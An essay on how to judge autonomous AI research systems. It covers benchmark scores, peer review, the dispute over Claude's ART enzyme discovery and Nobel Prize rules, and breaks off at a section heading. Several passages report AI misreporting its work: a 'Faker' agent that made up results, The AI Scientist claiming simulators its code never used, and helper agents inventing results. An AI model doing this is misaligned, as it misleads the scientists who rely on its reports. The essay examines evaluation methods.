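An end-to-end task tests whether a system can do a whole research project. In the Allen Institute's harder set of these tasks, the agent receives a hypothesis about language models or similar software, along with what to vary, compare and measure. It must write the code, run the experiments and produce a report. A language model marks the report, code and result files against a list of requirements.

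Qiushi Engine, from Zhejiang University in China, had the highest score on the leaderboard in early September 2026. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* that their system, running on a DeepSeek model, met an average of 81.6% of the requirements. The next-best system averaged 65.5%. Qiushi took about ten hours and cost $15 per project, and it met every requirement in four of the 40 projects. That is close to the result expected if it had an independent 82% chance of meeting each requirement. The projects averaged 12.7 requirements, and 0.82 to the power of 12.7 is about 8%, or three projects in 40.

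The progress since 2025 is real but hard to measure. The increase from one complete project to four could be partly luck, and Qiushi used its own tools instead of the standard ones. The marking also seems to have changed. Asta Panda, one of the Allen Institute's agents, averaged 68.2% in the 2025 paper but 56.5% on the 2026 leaderboard, at exactly the same cost per project. A stricter model probably re-marked the same runs, in which case the average has improved by more than the difference between the published scores.

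A low score can be weak evidence that an agent is able to do research. Bragg and colleagues included an agent called Faker, which made up its results. It scored 25% on the harder projects and 39% on the easier ones, where a simple GPT-5 agent that actually tried to do the research scored 30%. Faker never met all the requirements of a project, which is a good reason to look at how many projects an agent completes as well as its average score.

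A system can also get a perfect score without discovering anything. In one of the four projects on which Qiushi got a perfect score, it had to build a method for recognising emotions in dialogue. The method hardly worked, scoring between 0 and 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the random numbers used in training. Qiushi still deserved full marks for completing the work, because it repeated the runs, did the statistics and reported the poor result.

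In 16 of the 40 projects, it left out repeated runs or statistical tests that the task required. This was its most common failing and is more worrying for science, because without those checks nobody can tell a real effect from chance.

Other projects failed for reasons that had little to do with research ability. One required GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two old language models that Qiushi could not access, so it failed six requirements. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) counts such breakdowns separately from wrong scientific answers. That seems fair when judging how well a system reasons, but the breakdowns still matter when judging whether it can finish a project.

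Systems also start with different amounts of help. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that some begin with working code and others with only a question or a dataset, so their scores are not directly comparable. *ASI-Bench* (2026) handles this well by keeping the goal, data and scoring the same while giving the agent less and less guidance on method. This should show how much of the planning the agent can do on its own.

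Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ARAC*, instead score how closely a system follows the way good human researchers work. The best of 11 systems scored 67.9 out of 100. This method could expose careless work that happens to reach a correct answer, but it would also penalise a machine for exploring in ways people never do, which is what Kitano hopes machines will do.

### The AI Scientist and peer review

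Sakana's system, The AI Scientist, produces complete machine learning papers. It proposes an idea, edits code, runs experiments, writes up the results and reviews its own paper. The 2024 version needed people to supply working code for each topic. The 2025 version works without that code, tries many variations of an experiment and follows up the promising ones.

In 2025, Sakana submitted three papers written by the second version of its AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The reviewers did not know who had written them. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. This was impressive because the software had done the whole project and satisfied independent reviewers, but workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference. Another system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference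 that year, although people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Developers can take advantage of this inconsistency because AI systems can write many papers cheaply. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and one who submits ten has an 89% chance. An acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence of a system's ability when the developer reports every submission, as Sakana did with its three.

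Reviewers rarely check the code, where many of the problems are. The independent evaluation of the first version found that five of its twelve ideas (42%) never ran because of coding errors. Twelve is a small sample, and the second version may be more reliable. But *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a rival system, describes a project in which the second version claimed to have used two standard particle-physics simulators, when its code had actually fitted a simple formula to data it had generated itself. A reviewer could not have discovered this from the paper alone. According to *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), researchers catch faults such as misused metrics and results selected after the fact far more effectively from logs and code than from the finished paper.

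### Checking Kosmos one statement at a time

Edison Scientific had scientists check individual statements from reports by Kosmos, its system for analysing data and literature. Under the instructions in *Kosmos* (2025), the scientists independently repeated the analysis behind each data-based statement and marked the statement as supported, refuted or unsure. They checked statements about earlier research against the literature, and judged only whether each interpretation followed from the rest of the report.

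The scientists found about 79% of the statements accurate, but only about 58% of the interpretations. This is a serious weakness because readers usually want the interpretation most. Mistakes also compound. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with an independent 79% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 31% of the time.

Even so, this audit is more informative than a reviewer's overall score, since it shows which parts of a report to distrust. But it can miss faults in the data, such as an unrepresentative group of patients, because a scientist who repeats an analysis on the same data will repeat those faults too. It also doesn't test whether an accurate statement is new or worth knowing.

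### Giving an agent a question that experts have just answered

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding test of judgement so far. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers, and so knew the questions thoroughly, graded the results.

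The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, but had no complaint about the engineering. The agents fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete manuscripts, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' initial hypotheses were also sensible and resembled those the human researchers had started with.

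When early experiments failed, the agents gave up good ideas too quickly, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then argued in its paper that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. One grader called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

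The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and their own reviewing agent did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds. These reviews raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better experiment. In the compounding formula, only failures that a system both finds and fixes count towards c. The agents were good at finding and fixing factual errors, and caught all five cases in which a helper agent had invented or misreported a result, but they were bad at it when the whole approach was wrong.

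Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Some of the team, which includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people, and they say this could have influenced the design. But a repeat of the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar faults. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving little to test its best one properly.

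Newer models may do better, since Claude Opus 5.5 has beaten human experts at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*. But although Kirgis and colleagues' questions came without quick feedback or a clear score, people still chose them. An agent that passed this test would have shown that it could answer a good research question, but might still be unable to find one.

### How to judge a new claim

When a company announces that its system has done a research project by itself, it usually offers one or more of the kinds of evidence below, listed from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column applies them to The AI Scientist.

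| Evidence | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|
| The developer's own scores | Its automated reviewer rates papers higher when the system uses newer models and more computing |
| Tests by outsiders that count every attempt | First version: seven of 12 ideas ran |
| Blind peer review, with every submission reported | Second version: one of three papers passed at a workshop |
| Specialists check the code, data and logs | First version: an invalid experiment. Second version: methods that the code never used |
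| Independent scientists reproduce a new finding | None known |

The order is only a guide. For example, passing a careful end-to-end test on forty projects would be better evidence than getting one paper accepted by luck. At every level, it also matters who chose the question and how often people intervened, because a reproduced finding is weak evidence of autonomy if a scientist steered the work.

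By this standard, The AI Scientist can sometimes take a machine learning project from idea to a paper that workshop reviewers would accept, but it is unreliable, and its papers need checking against its code. Qiushi's scores suggest that newer systems complete more of the required work, but the scores come from different tasks. Qiushi's developers also have not shown that specialists would accept its conclusions.

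## Who decides that an AI has made an important discovery?

Even if an AI scientist completes a whole project by itself and another laboratory reproduces the result, other scientists still have to notice the result, work out what it means and use it. Some historians, sociologists and psychologists think these later steps are what turn a finding into a discovery. If they are right, neither an AI system, however capable, nor a person can make a discovery alone.

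### Who discovered oxygen?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn argues that there is no exact answer to who discovered oxygen or when. The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele probably made the gas first, but he published too late to influence anyone. Joseph Priestley collected it in 1774 and took it for laughing gas. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning things gave off. By 1777 Antoine Lavoisier had concluded that it was a separate gas and one of the two main parts of air. But he also believed that oxygen made acids acidic and that the gas contained a heat fluid called caloric. Chemists gave up the idea about acids after 1810 and caloric only in the 1860s.

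Kuhn argues that a discovery involves recognising both that something exists and what it is, which takes time and often several people. In the case of oxygen, counting anyone who had the gas in a jar would include everyone who ever bottled air, while requiring a correct understanding of it would exclude even Lavoisier. A similar problem would arise if an AI system flagged a strange signal in 2028 and physicists explained it in 2033.

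Other writers give the scientific community a larger part. In *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981), the sociologist Augustine Brannigan treats discovery as a status that people grant to an announcement when it seems true, new and the product of proper research. The historian Simon Schaffer argues in *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy* (1986) that "discovery" is a label scientists attach afterwards. He links the heroic picture of the lone discoverer to the specialised disciplines that formed around 1800. Uranus fits their view. Astronomers had recorded it as a star at least seventeen times before 1781, when William Herschel reported it as a comet. Other astronomers then calculated its orbit and decided that he had found a planet.

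The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi argued in *Society, Culture, and Person* (1988) that creativity requires both a person who produces something new and a "field" of experts who decide whether to add it to what the culture already knows. He accepted that the painter Raphael could therefore be creative in the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, when critics admired him, and less so in between. An AI system that produced a million new ideas would not be creative in this sense until experts took up some of them.

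A community could still credit a machine with a discovery. Some philosophers rule this out because they think a discoverer needs abilities that AI systems lack, such as general understanding or awareness of its own thinking. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, reject this view and argue that discovery depends on successfully negotiating gaps in knowledge, whatever goes on inside the discoverer. The history of oxygen gives their argument some support, since a strict requirement of understanding would also exclude Priestley, who defended phlogiston until he died.

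### Mendel's peas

Realists reply that a result can be true and important before anyone notices. They often cite Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno who bred peas. When he crossed plants that had round seeds with plants that had wrinkled ones, all the offspring had round seeds. In the next generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. To explain this, he proposed that each plant carries two factors for seed shape and passes on one of them at random. Three of the four possible combinations then include the factor for roundness. He published in 1866, but biologists mostly ignored the explanation until 1900, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results.

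Peas inherited their shape in the same way before and after biologists recognized Mendel's work in 1900. If a finding became a discovery only when others recognized it, Mendel would have discovered nothing in his lifetime and become a discoverer sixteen years after his death. It would also be hard to say what mistake the biologists of the 1870s made, since there would have been no discovery to miss.

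In *The Reification of Mendel* (1979), Brannigan argues that Mendel's contemporaries read his paper as a study of hybrids, which it largely was, and that later geneticists found their own theory in it. De Vries had also published before Correns, which gave Correns a motive to credit Mendel and so deny his rival priority. This may well explain how Mendel became famous, but it doesn't show that the ratio he reported was wrong, or that it mattered less in 1866 than in 1900.

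The two sides are partly talking about different things. Importance falls between truth, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and credit, which depends entirely on other people. A finding becomes important through what it explains and what people can do with it, and these may take decades to learn. Specialists' judgement that a discovery is Nobel-level is evidence of its importance, but it can come late or be wrong. An AI scientist might therefore make such a discovery by 2030 without anyone being able to say so that year.

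### How late recognition can be

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for those that drew little attention for years and then a great deal. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the actual citations fell below the line:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

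Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 20 over ten years scores 0. One with no citations in its first ten years and 20 in the eleventh scores 90.

The scores formed a continuous range, with no separate class of neglected papers, so delayed recognition is an ordinary part of science, and the delay is sometimes extreme. One of the highest scores went to a 1958 method for making graphite oxide, which became popular around 2007, after physicists had isolated graphene and chemists wanted a cheap way to produce it. Another went to a 1935 paper by Albert Einstein and two colleagues, so even a very famous author does not guarantee attention. Researchers in another discipline eventually took up many of the top papers.

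New combinations of ideas seem especially likely to be recognized late. In *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan looked at papers from 2001 that cited journals no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the 1% most cited, but less likely to be there in the first few years.

AI could shorten these delays by connecting papers from different fields, as Don Swanson did. But people might still take as long to recognize an AI scientist's own results as anyone else's, because they would have to believe the results and find a use for them.

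Reputation matters too. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. Every reviewer received the same text, but some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither:

| Author shown | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
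|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Smith | 23% |

A laureate's record gives reviewers some information, but probably not enough to justify a difference of 42 percentage points when they can read the paper itself. Reviewers could treat an AI scientist like a laureate or like an unknown researcher, depending on whether they saw it as the product of a famous company or as an unknown program.

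### What Claude found

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. It said Claude had worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system involves reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Some bacteria use them to detect invading viruses, and biotechnologists use them as tools.

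Biologists look for new enzyme systems in databases of DNA from sources such as soil and seawater. The usual software sorts the sequences by features people chose in advance, so it misses other unusual features. An expert reading the DNA might notice them, but nobody can read billions of sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues investigated whether language models could do this reading.

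Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases and asked it to find interesting new ones (The Irish Times, 2026, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reprinted from The New York Times). About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and processed some 210 million tokens. The agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out about 3,500 candidate systems and wrote detailed reports on 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*).

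The scientists had suggested looking for unfamiliar partner genes beside the enzyme, but their instructions did not mention repeated DNA. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* reports that one agent told another to check the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of enzymes. The second agent read it as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and noted that a short motif repeated at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared them with known systems and the literature, and wrote a report for the scientists.

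This is one of the better answers so far to Duncan Haldane's doubt about whether AI can make accidental discoveries. The agent noticed a feature nobody had told it to look for and saw that it might matter. But the scientists had asked for interesting systems, so finding something strange was part of the task. Robin Warren only had to report on an inflamed stomach, and he could have ignored the blue line and still done his job.

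The complete system consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. Anthropic named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. It occurs mainly in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool, but the gaps between them are 120 to 220 letters long instead of about 30, and the system lacks the genes for CRISPR's cutting proteins.

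People did the laboratory work. They put the repeated DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which produced short RNA molecules from it, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. Data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers showed the same thing during a real infection. Fifteen minutes after the virus entered the cell, these molecules made up as much as 8% of the RNA copied from the virus's DNA. A virus probably would not make so much of something useless, so the repeats are likely to have a function. Nobody has shown what that function is, or even that the enzyme works.

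### Whether it was important

Dario Amodei wrote on the day of the announcement that Claude had led the discovery of "a molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

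Other biologists were annoyed. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 28 September about a biologist's post that spread widely and won the support of Eli Lilly's chief executive. The biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. MIT Technology Review agreed that the agents had helped with laboratory grunt work but denied that they had made a discovery. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes the usual path to a breakthrough in this field, in which a biologist finds an odd sequence, learns what its enzyme does, and then gets the enzyme to do something useful.

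CRISPR began with biologists noticing repeats in DNA, and its Nobel Prize, in 2020, went to Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna for the editing tool that eventually followed. At best, Claude has done something like noticing the repeats. The repeats now look important because of what others did with them over the next 25 years, and most odd patterns in DNA have led to nothing similar. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called ART "very interesting preliminary results", which seems about right.

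The critics may set the bar too high in saying that finding a pattern is not discovery at all. Astronomers credit Herschel with discovering Uranus, although he thought it was a comet. But astronomers later established that it was a planet, and nobody yet knows what ART is.

### Whether it was new

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic claimed one new finding, that the row of repeats and the extra protein are parts of one system. Anthropic never claimed to have found the enzyme itself. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described one in a jumbo phage called MarsHill, together with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein.

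A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had come across the enzymes in 2022, and he is listed as a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. His group calls them "jumbotrons". By his account, the group had known about the repeats for more than a year and had found the RNA genes with the help of the same 2022 infection data that Anthropic used. The group had not published any of this. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that he had talked with Mestre about the systems for years and that "many of us know about these systems".

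Mestre had also told Claude about his work. He had used it for about three years to write code and edit drafts, and had given it his dissertation and a manuscript about jumbotrons. The New York Times examined messages and other records that seemed to confirm how much he had relied on it. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on his work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

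Anthropic's first point does not contradict Mestre, who never said he had published. His group may have found the system first, and Claude may still have found it independently. Scientists often reach the same result separately, as de Vries and Correns did with Mendel's ratios.

Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic used his work. He told CNN he now thinks it more plausible that people contributed much more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work in Doudna's laboratory. Their expertise could have shaped the choice of enzyme, the examples and the advice about neighbouring genes.

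Yoon and colleagues say their records show that Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly, and that they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated sequences. This is good evidence of how the agent saw the pattern once it was looking, but weaker evidence of why another agent had sent it to that stretch of DNA. An innocent explanation is that the 2021 paper had already pointed out the non-coding region.

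The New York Times reports that Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts. Publishing them with the complete logs would show how much direction people gave. To test for leaked knowledge, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his findings and that had no access to later material. If that model also found the repeats, the suspicion of a leak would largely disappear. If it failed, nobody would learn much, because an older model might be worse at the task.

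José Penadés had a similar worry when Google's co-scientist gave him his own team's unpublished answer to a question about antibiotic resistance. According to Google DeepMind, he first thought someone had broken into his computer, and he emailed Google to check. Google told him it had not seen his work. In both cases, the company accused of having an unfair advantage also held the records that could settle the matter.

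On 9 October there was still no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, and nobody seems to have settled the dispute since. The separate claims stand roughly like this:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The repeats are real | Well supported; two groups report them |
| Cells make short RNAs from them | Supported, by Anthropic's experiment and older data |
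| The enzyme works and uses those RNAs | Not shown |
| The system can edit genes | Not shown |
| Nobody had published the whole system before | No earlier publication has come to light |
| Nobody had found it before | Probably false |
| Claude found it with only high-level direction | Disputed |

### More results than readers

The agents wrote 20 reports in less than a day. If one biologist took a month to test each system, that day's work would take her 20 months to test, and Anthropic could run the search again the next day. On Csikszentmihalyi's account, discoveries would then depend less on how many ideas machines produced than on how many a field could consider.

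Specialists with too much to read will probably rely more on shortcuts such as an author's name. That would favour a few well-known companies and leave good results from elsewhere unread. Other AI systems could help sort the results, but a system trained on past citations might repeat the field's habits, including its slowness to accept new combinations of ideas.

Companies can also announce that a result is important before specialists have had time to judge it. The New York Times reports that Anthropic is expected to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, so the company benefits if people think its models make discoveries. Anthropic published a technical report and said that ART's function was unknown, but the report had not been peer reviewed, and most people saw the comparison with CRISPR before they saw any objection. Investors reacted within days, although it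 could take years to find out what ART does.

It is harder to predict how reviewers will treat AI's work. Some may mark it down without reading it, as Peter Woit's "Slopocalypse" post suggests. Others may mark it up because it comes from a famous laboratory or because they are impressed that a machine can do science at all. Journals could easily adapt the experiment with Smith and Inoua by sending one paper to three groups of reviewers. They would tell one group that the author is an unknown researcher, tell another that it is an AI system from a leading company, and not name the author to the third. Until someone does this, blind review is the safer way to compare AI's work with people's.

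Disputes over credit may also change what scientists are willing to tell an AI. Mestre says he is ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models. Finkelstein expects many others to hesitate before entering unpublished results. If they withhold those results, AI systems will have less information about what people have already found, and companies will be more likely to announce a discovery as new when another laboratory has been working on it for years.

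## Nobel rules and the delay before a prize

If ART, the enzyme system that Claude found, eventually becomes a gene-editing tool as useful as CRISPR, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the physics and chemistry prizes, might want to honour the discovery. The candidates would include the six people who wrote Anthropic's report, Mario Rodríguez Mestre's group in Copenhagen, and whoever made the editing tool work. At most three of them could share the prize, and Claude would not be eligible. If the Academy took as long as it usually does now, it would announce the prize in the 2050s.

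### Who can win

In his will of 1895, Alfred Nobel left each science prize to "the person" who had made the most important advance in a field during the previous year. The statutes of the Nobel Foundation turn this into working rules, and several of them affect AI scientists:

| Rule | What it means for a discovery made by AI |
|---|---|
| A qualified person must nominate the candidate in writing, and nobody may apply for themselves | An AI would need a human to put its name forward |
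| Written work counts only after publication in some form | A company cannot win for a paper it keeps secret |
| A prize can cover at most two works and three people | Most of the people behind a large AI system would get nothing |
| Work by someone who has since died does not count | The scientists behind the AI have to outlive the wait |
| Each awarding body decides whether institutions can win | The Academy could choose a company or a laboratory |
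| The committees' papers stay secret for at least 50 years | Nobody can soon check how a committee treated an AI |

The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences* allow physics and chemistry nominations from the Academy's members, the two Nobel committees, past winners of the two prizes, and professors of physics and chemistry in the Nordic countries. The Academy also picks professors from at least six other universities and can invite anyone else to nominate. The Nobel Foundation's *Statutes of the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet* list who may nominate for the medicine prize.

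The secrecy rule makes Hiroaki Kitano's test hard to check. Under that test, his challenge succeeds once the committee is confused about a possible recipient. If that happened in 2050, historians could not read the committee's records before 2100, and even then the records may not mention disagreements over the decision.

### Whether the rules exclude AI

The Nobel statutes do not mention AI, but they allow prizes only for persons, institutions or associations, and on any ordinary reading an AI system is none of these.

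The Nobel Foundation's *Special regulations for the award of the Nobel Peace Prize* expressly allow awards to institutions, and many organisations have won that prize. The rules for physics and chemistry do not settle whether institutions can win. The Academy has only ever chosen people for those prizes, but under the current statutes it could choose a company that owns an AI system, such as Anthropic, though not a system such as Claude.

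Choosing individuals for a prize is already difficult without AI. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025) examines 683 papers behind prizes awarded from 1905 to 2016. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.5 in the early 1900s to 4.5 by 2016, so a smaller share of each team now wins. The main AlphaFold paper had 34 authors, two of whom became laureates. An autonomous discovery would make the choice harder, because the Academy would have to pick at most three people from those who built the model, those who ran it and those who tested its idea.

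The committee could also decide that none of the people involved had made the discovery. Eva Olsson, a physicist on the Nobel Committee for Physics, said in September 2026 that the committee focuses on who made an advance first, and that AI will not change how it identifies winners, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI가 과학 바꿔도 노벨상 원칙 불변* (2026). This approach works well when a scientist has used AI as a tool. If the AI chose the question and found the answer, this approach would identify the AI as the discoverer, and an AI cannot win. The committee would then have to reward someone who did less, or choose other work.

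Hanna Stjärne, the Nobel Foundation's executive director, said at the same event in Seoul that the criterion would remain an achievement that benefits humankind. Neither she nor Olsson seems to have said what would happen if no person deserved the credit. Two laureates at the event disagreed about whether an AI could win. Brian Schmidt, who shared the 2011 physics prize, thought an AI able to ask and pursue its own questions would begin a new era in science but still could not win. Craig Mello, who shared the 2006 medicine prize, suggested it might, since the prize honours discoveries (Seoul Shinmun's *AI 발전하더라도 인간 역할은 변함 없어* (2026)).

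A human winner could not make an AI system a laureate by giving it the prize. After the Venezuelan politician María Corina Machado gave her Peace Prize medal to Donald Trump in January 2026, the Nobel Foundation said that nobody can pass on a prize, "even symbolically", according to EdexLive's *Nobel Foundation restates that Nobel Prizes are non-transferable*.

Adopting Mello's view would probably require amending the Nobel Foundation's statutes. The four awarding bodies vote on an amendment before the Foundation's board can adopt it. The Academy of Sciences has two votes and the others have one each, and a proposal needs at least three of the five. The board cannot rewrite Nobel's will, but the statutes already interpret it broadly. The will specifies work done "during the preceding year", and the statutes also allow prizes for older work whose significance has only recently become apparent.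 A new clause could similarly broaden the meaning of "person". The limit of three winners may be harder to remove, because it also appears in an 1898 settlement with Nobel's heirs.

### How long winners wait

Nobel wanted to reward recent work, but prizes for such work soon became rare. According to *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008), only four physics prizes had gone to a discovery less than a year old.

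The award lag is the number of years between a discovery and the prize given for it. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, measured it for all three sciences, mostly by taking dates of publication from the Nobel Foundation's website:

| | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize within 10 years, before 1940 | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| Prize within 10 years, after 1985 | 15% | 18% | 9% |
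| Prize after more than 20 years, before 1940 | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| Prize after more than 20 years, after 1985 | 60% | 52% | 49% |

The median lag after 1985 was therefore more than 20 years in physics and chemistry, and about 20 in medicine. (In a letter to *Nature* the same year, Santo Fortunato, one of the team, and others gave 45% instead of 49% for the last figure, which would put the median for medicine slightly lower.) The researchers found that the lag had grown faster than a straight line, and fitted this curve to it:

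Δ(t) = c · exp(αt)

The delay between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has grown exponentially, by about 1.2% a year in physics and 0.8% a year in chemistry and medicine. At these rates, it doubles about every 58 years in physics and every 87 years in the other two fields.

Later figures are higher still. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reported in 2023 that the average lag over the previous decade was 30 years in chemistry, the longest of the three sciences, and 26 in medicine, the shortest. A few very long waits can raise an average above the median. Syukuro Manabe, for instance, won a share of the 2021 physics prize for climate modelling he did in the 1960s (Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends*). Lower averages, such as 12 years for physics, include the early decades, when committees moved faster.

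The trend cannot continue forever, because the winners have to be alive. Becattini and colleagues projected that by the end of this century the average age of new laureates in physics or chemistry would exceed American life expectancy. Fortunato has suggested allowing posthumous awards. Harmsen (2014) reports in *Scientists sound alarm over long wait for Nobel prize* that Sven Lidin, who then chaired the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, objected that the prize would stop showing the public that science is happening today. The delay would also matter for an AI's discoveries, because the people who might accept a prize for its work would still age. A researcher who was 55 when her system made a discovery would be 85 after a typical wait in chemistry.

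### Why they wait

Some discoveries have to be confirmed before they win a prize. In 1964 Peter Higgs, and separately François Englert and Robert Brout, proposed a field that gives elementary particles their mass. The theory implied a new particle, later called the Higgs boson, but nobody could build a machine powerful enough to find it until this century. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery in 2012. Higgs and Englert won the prize the next year. Brout had died in 2011, and the thousands of physicists who found the particle received no share.

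The Nobel committee awarded the prize for Higgs's theory 49 years after he proposed it, and one year after experiments found evidence for it. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran's work on quantum gravity is in a worse position than Higgs's was in 1964, because it does not yet predict anything an experiment could look for.

Discoveries that begin with a surprise tend to wait longer for a prize once they are complete. Schindler compared physics prizes for things that scientists predicted and then observed with prizes for things they observed first and explained later. Once scientists had both the observation and the explanation, the committee took more than twice as long to reward the second kind. He expected this because it is harder to be sure about something that no theory had predicted. If this tendency holds, an AI that confirms a good prediction will win sooner than one that notices an odd pattern,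 as Claude did with ART.

Committees also wait to see what use people make of a discovery. Bengt Nordén's three criteria are that a discovery should be useful, have wide impact and open the way to further understanding, and all of them depend on what happens after the discovery. Lidin said that an advance typically takes about 20 years to mature into a Nobel Prize, and that every year many "amazing discoveries" turn out to be less amazing than they seemed. In 1989, for example, two scientists announced nuclear fusion at close to room temperature, which would have solved most of the world's energy problems, but nobody has confirmed it.

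Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize for work done in the 1990s, told Times Higher Education that AI will not shorten this wait by much, because a committee has to know that a result is not "just a flash in the pan". He is probably right about medicines and materials, which people have to test and use for years.

The remaining explanation for the delay is a backlog of prizeworthy work. If a field produces three prizeworthy works a year and the committee can honour two, the backlog grows by one a year. After 20 years it contains 20 works, enough for ten years of prizes. If AI raised the field's output to ten a year, a backlog starting from zero would reach 80 works after ten years. That is enough for 40 years of prizes, and most of those works would never win. The dozens of AI-assisted breakthroughs that Pushmeet Kohli forecasts in five years would lengthen the backlog in this way.

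Becattini and colleagues think great discoveries have become rarer, so committees have to look further back to find them. They doubt that a queue explains the trend, because committees still recognise some discoveries quickly, such as graphene, and recent decades do not seem to have produced anything like relativity. But a committee with a long queue would also recognise an outstanding discovery quickly. The lack of another relativity is weak evidence too, because recent work of that importance may not have won recognition yet. Both causes could be at work, and they have different consequences for AI. A great discovery made by AI should stand out and win early if such discoveries are rare, but if there is already a queue, AI will make it longer.

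### The fast exceptions

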